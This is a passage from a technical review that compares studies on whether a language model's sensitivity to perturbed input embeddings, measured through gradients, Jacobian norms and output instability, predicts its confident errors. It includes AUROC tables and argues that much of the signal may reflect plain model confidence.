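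The score also contains no information about direction, as Okutomi acknowledges, so the result is evidence against the Jacobian norm as a detector of confident errors, but much weaker evidence against epsilon-to-flip.

### Gradient sensitivity and stubborn errors

Liew and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with a different score. They call an error stubborn if the model gives the same wrong answer confidently and consistently. They hypothesize that well-learned facts lie in flat regions of the loss, where changing the model's weights has little effect on the loss, and that stubborn errors lie in sharp regions.

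Their method, Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity, takes the model's own answer as the target and computes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the weights of the last layer. It then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the input embeddings and computes the gradient again, giving $g'$. The score is

$$S = \lVert g\rVert\,\big(1 - \cos(g, g')\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 if both gradients point in the same direction. Only the tokens of the answer's main entity count, such as a person's name.

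They compared this score with six others on trivia questions (TriviaQA), questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD), Google queries (Natural Questions) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). Four of the six used output probabilities, sampled answers or the model's assessment of its own answer, and two used the geometry of hidden states. To isolate errors the model makes consistently, they also sampled five answers per question and kept only questions whose answers largely agreed in meaning. The table gives the AUROC of their score, followed by that of the best of the other six.

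| Answers tested | Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | TriviaQA | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.72 |
| All | SQuAD | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.68 |
| All | Natural Questions | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.70 |
| All | SVAMP | 0.89 / 0.79 | 0.97 / 0.94 |
| Consistent only | TriviaQA | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.69 |
| Consistent only | SQuAD | 0.74 / 0.62 | 0.78 / 0.66 |
| Consistent only | Natural Questions | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.76 |

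The score also had the highest AUROC on all four datasets with Mistral 7B, ranging from 0.77 to 0.93. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions, its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.70 across the three models, which was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than that of the next best method.

The lead depends on how we judge whether an answer is right. These results count an answer as right if its meaning is similar enough to the reference. When Liew and colleagues judged answers by word overlap instead, their score came first in only 6 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

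It is also unclear how much the score just reflects the model's confidence. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is the probability vector minus the one-hot vector for the chosen token. Its length is between $1-p$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$, so it shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more confident. The gradient $g$ is this vector multiplied by a matrix that describes how the weights affect the logits, so, other things equal, $\lVert g\rVert$ is larger when the model is less confident.

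Selecting consistent answers doesn't remove this effect. An answer with a probability of 0.8 appears in all five samples a third of the time, so the model's confidence can still vary across the selected questions. Liew and colleagues don't compare their score with the plain probability or margin of the entity's tokens. They do compare it with an entropy based on token probabilities, but that entropy covers the whole answer, including filler words.

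The choice of perturbation seems to matter little. For Llama 3 8B, the default noise is already 14 times as long as the embeddings. Raising it tenfold makes the input almost pure noise, yet the AUROC stayed at 0.79 to 0.81 on the three question-answering datasets. Local geometry can't explain this result. Replacing the noise with an irrelevant sentence, "I just drank a coffee", worked nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.81. If almost any disturbance works, the length of the clean gradient may account for most of the predictive power, but the paper doesn't report how well that length predicts errors by itself.

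As evidence for their hypothesis, they measured the sharpness of the loss, defined as the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian with respect to the weights, for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors, all with a probability above 0.8. Sharpness was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors as for the facts, and its correlation with their score was 0.855. For two tokens, sharpness is approximately $p(1-p)\lVert\nabla m\rVert^2$, where the gradient is also with respect to the weights. If the facts typically had a probability of 0.95 and the errors 0.86, the difference in confidence alone would make sharpness 2.5 times as large for the errors.

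One of their results suggests that the score reflects more than confidence. They also computed it from the weights of the unembedding matrix, where the gradient's length depends almost entirely on the probabilities and the length of the final hidden state. The AUROC was only 0.46 to 0.76, well below the values for the last layer. But this version still includes the factor for the change in direction, which may have lowered the AUROC, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

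### Finding the faulty step in a solution

Wen and colleagues used a score that is closer to the measures in this report. They add noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to all embeddings of the question and the response, repeat this 20 times, and record how much the log-probability of each generated token varies. To first order, the variance is

$$\sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla\log p\rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and the gradient is with respect to the preceding embeddings. In their adversarial version, every coordinate moves by 0.0001 in the direction that makes the whole response less likely. A token's score is the drop in its log-probability.

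They collected 300 faulty responses per model from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and another 300 from the logic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each response, and a human inspector agreed in 93.9% of 180 cases. Each step is a sentence, scored by its highest-scoring token. The table shows how often the first wrong step was among the 10% of steps with the highest scores. Random guessing would find it roughly 10% of the time.

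| Score | MATH: Llama 3.1 8B | MATH: Qwen2.5 7B | MATH: Mistral 7B | Logic: Llama 3.1 8B | Logic: Qwen2.5 7B | Logic: Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability | 19% | 21% | 16% | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Entropy | 20% | 23% | 14% | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| Random changes to the weights | 27% | 26% | 28% | 27% | 29% | 25% |
| Random noise in the embeddings | 40% | 33% | 31% | 33% | 38% | 28% |
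| Adversarial change to the embeddings | 45% | 35% | 34% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

This is the best evidence that sensitivity contains information about errors that confidence lacks, because the test compares sensitivity with probability and entropy at the same tokens. The test omits the margin, but the margin is unlikely to do much better than probability or entropy.

Part of the advantage may come from ignoring unimportant words. Sensitive tokens tend to be ones that state a result, and those are the tokens that can be wrong. Another method, CCP, uses probabilities but ignores function words and alternatives with the same meaning. On MATH, it found 31% of the faulty steps for Qwen, almost as many as adding random noise to the embeddings did. But for Llama it found only 20%, half as many as random noise did, so ignoring such words can't fully explain the advantage.

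On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the adversarial score detected 32% of faulty steps for gpt-oss-20b and 36% for Qwen3.5-27B. CCP, the next best method, detected 23% and 30%. With 100 responses per model, these differences are uncertain.

Wen and colleagues also looked for steps that were right but could easily have been wrong. They regenerated each of the highest-scoring steps ten times and took the error rate of the step that went wrong most often. For Llama on MATH, this rate averaged 31% when they ranked steps by the adversarial score and 22% when they ranked them by low probability.

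The scores had some practical value. Llama reached 43% accuracy on 100 precalculus problems by voting among ten responses. When GPT-5.6 reviewed the flagged steps of unreliable responses and Llama revised them, accuracy rose to 51% if the steps were flagged using the adversarial score, but stayed at 43% if they were flagged for low probability. This gain depends on having a stronger model or a person to review the steps.

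The main test uses only responses known to contain an error, so it measures how well the scores locate errors within a response, not how well they identify which responses contain errors. The researchers warn that scores may not be comparable between questions. They also tested error detection on factual claims in celebrity biographies, where their two scores had AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68. Checking each claim against several sampled responses gave AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.89.

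### Why the studies disagree

All three studies add noise to the input embeddings, but they measure its effect on different quantities and count different errors. The relative lengths below come from Liew and colleagues' measurements on Llama 3 8B. Llama 3.1 8B, which the other two studies used, should be similar.

| | Okutomi | Liew and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise per coordinate | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
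| Length of noise relative to the embeddings | 1.4 | 14 | 0.14 |
| Quantity measured | movement of the final hidden state | gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's weights | change in a token's log-probability |
| Directly affected by confidence | no | yes | yes |
| Errors counted | confident errors, apparently GPT-4.1 mini's | the tested model's own wrong answers | first wrong step of a faulty response |
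| Main result | AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.55 (our estimate) | AUROC of 0.69 to 0.97 | 28 to 45% of faulty steps in the top 10% |

The size of the noise is probably not the cause. Okutomi found little difference over a 20-fold range of noise sizes. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, Liew and colleagues' AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.81 while the noise grew 1,000-fold. Their results for Llama 2 varied more, from 0.69 to 0.80 on SQuAD, but without a clear trend.

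The choice of measure matters more. The two scores that contain the factor $1-p$ predicted errors, and the one without it did not. Liew and colleagues define a stubborn error as one whose output probabilities hardly change when the embeddings do, so they assume, as Okutomi reports, that confident errors can be stable. The two papers contradict each other only if we treat the gradient with respect to the weights and the movement of the hidden state as the same kind of sensitivity.

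The type of error explains some of the rest. In the football puzzle, the text contained the information needed for the correct answer, and a small change to the text's embeddings shifted probability towards "right". When a model has learned a false fact, the question doesn't contain the information needed to correct it, so there is no particular reason to expect noise in the question to shift probability towards the true answer. This would explain why Wen and colleagues' scores worked for reasoning but did poorly for biographies. It also fits Komanduri and colleagues' finding that wrong answers were easier to change on average, but not on questions designed to elicit misconceptions.

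Liew and colleagues' good results on factual questions don't fit this explanation, unless they come mostly from confidence. Computing all three scores and the probability of the answer's tokens for the same answers would show whether confidence accounts for most of those results. None of the three studies measures epsilon-to-flip.

### Penalising sensitivity during training

Another kind of evidence comes from making models less sensitive and seeing whether they make fewer mistakes. *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2025) introduces a training method for this purpose called JacHess. It uses random probes to estimate the Frobenius norms of the Jacobian and Hessian of each layer's output with respect to the input embeddings, and adds these norms to the training objective. In the more successful version, training alternates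 between ordinary learning on labelled examples and reducing these norms on 1,000 unlabelled ones.

BERT, three OPT models and Llama 2 were fine-tuned on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table shows average scores over the tasks, with the penalty computed on unlabelled examples in every case.

| Model | No penalty | Logit Jacobian | Jacobians of all layers | Jacobians and Hessians of all layers |
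|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.2 | 75.3 | 76.4 | 78.3 |
| OPT 125M | 69.4 | 70.4 | 69.8 | 73.9 |
| OPT 1.3B | 82.6 | 83.0 | 82.1 | 84.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 84.4 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.3 | 89.5 |

The full method raised the average score by 2.0 to 4.5 points. Penalising only the logit Jacobian changed the score by at most 1 point and made Llama 2 slightly worse. Most of the gain came from penalising the Hessians, which measure curvature. Making this penalty too strong reduced the gain, probably because it smoothed the model too much.

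Calibration also improved. On the binary tasks, Llama 2's expected calibration error fell from 0.034 to 0.017. Its Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.167 to 0.089. In the other models, the calibration error fell by 17 to 35%. Some of the improvement in the Brier score comes from higher accuracy.

Robustness to changes in the text improved less consistently. When Jukić and Šnajder replaced 20% of tokens with a placeholder for unknown words, Llama 2's average score fell by 8.2 points without the penalty and by 6.6 points with it. OPT 6.7B's average score fell by 5.7 points with or without the penalty.

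These gains don't show that the norm predicts individual errors. Suppose the penalty halves the Jacobian norm for every question and wrong answers fall from 13 to 10 in 100. Within each model, the norm could still be the same for right and wrong answers, giving an AUROC of 0.5. A proper test would compare the norms for a single trained model's right and wrong answers, but Jukić and Šnajder don't report one.

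The penalty may also help for reasons unrelated to the sensitivity of particular predictions. It limits how closely the model can fit its training examples, and the better version uses additional text. Sensitivity can also fall with almost no change in accuracy, as when Hoffman and colleagues reduced the Jacobian norm about 30-fold. Similarly, Liu and colleagues optimised prompts with the Token Constraint Bound, but a better prompt doesn't show that the bound can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

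### Cheaper signals from the output

Some methods look for instability without perturbing the model or computing a derivative. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, use only the probabilities of the 50 most likely tokens at each step of a response. Their instability signal at step $t$ is

$$I_t = D_t + H_t,$$

where $D_t$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current and previous next-token distributions, and $H_t$ is the entropy. The score of a response is its highest $I_t$.

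On the first 300 GSM8K test problems, this score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.68 for Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.66 to 0.74 for Llama 3.2 1B. Its AUROC using only the first 50 tokens was still 0.61 for Qwen and 0.67 for Llama when both models always chose the most likely token.

Most of the information seems to come from the entropy, since Llama's AUROC fell to about 0.52 without it. This makes sense because neighbouring positions in a sentence usually have different words, so the two distributions often barely overlap. The divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69, and almost every response will come close to that limit at some step. The signal therefore largely measures how uncertain the model is at its least certain step.

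The timing of peak instability may also help predict wrong answers. Among 100 responses by Llama, 46% of those where instability peaked in the first quarter were right, compared with 14% of those where it peaked in the second half. Only 14 responses peaked that late, so the difference is uncertain. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model has time to recover from early instability, which is another reason a sensitive step may not lead to a wrong answer.

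*CrossHallu* uses a related feature, the largest jump in token confidence during generation. It calls this jump a gradient but does not compute a derivative of the model. How well the feature separated right from wrong answers varied with the model and dataset.

These output-based signals take little compute because they need only a normal run of the model, and some commercial interfaces provide the probabilities. On TriviaQA, Liew and colleagues' score took about 2.4 times as long to compute as the entropy-based scores, and it requires access to the weights. But the output-based signals also have difficulty detecting confident errors. On ReClor, the set of logical reading questions, Chen and colleagues' score had an AUROC below 0.5. The models answered very few of these questions correctly, and most of their wrong answers were stable.
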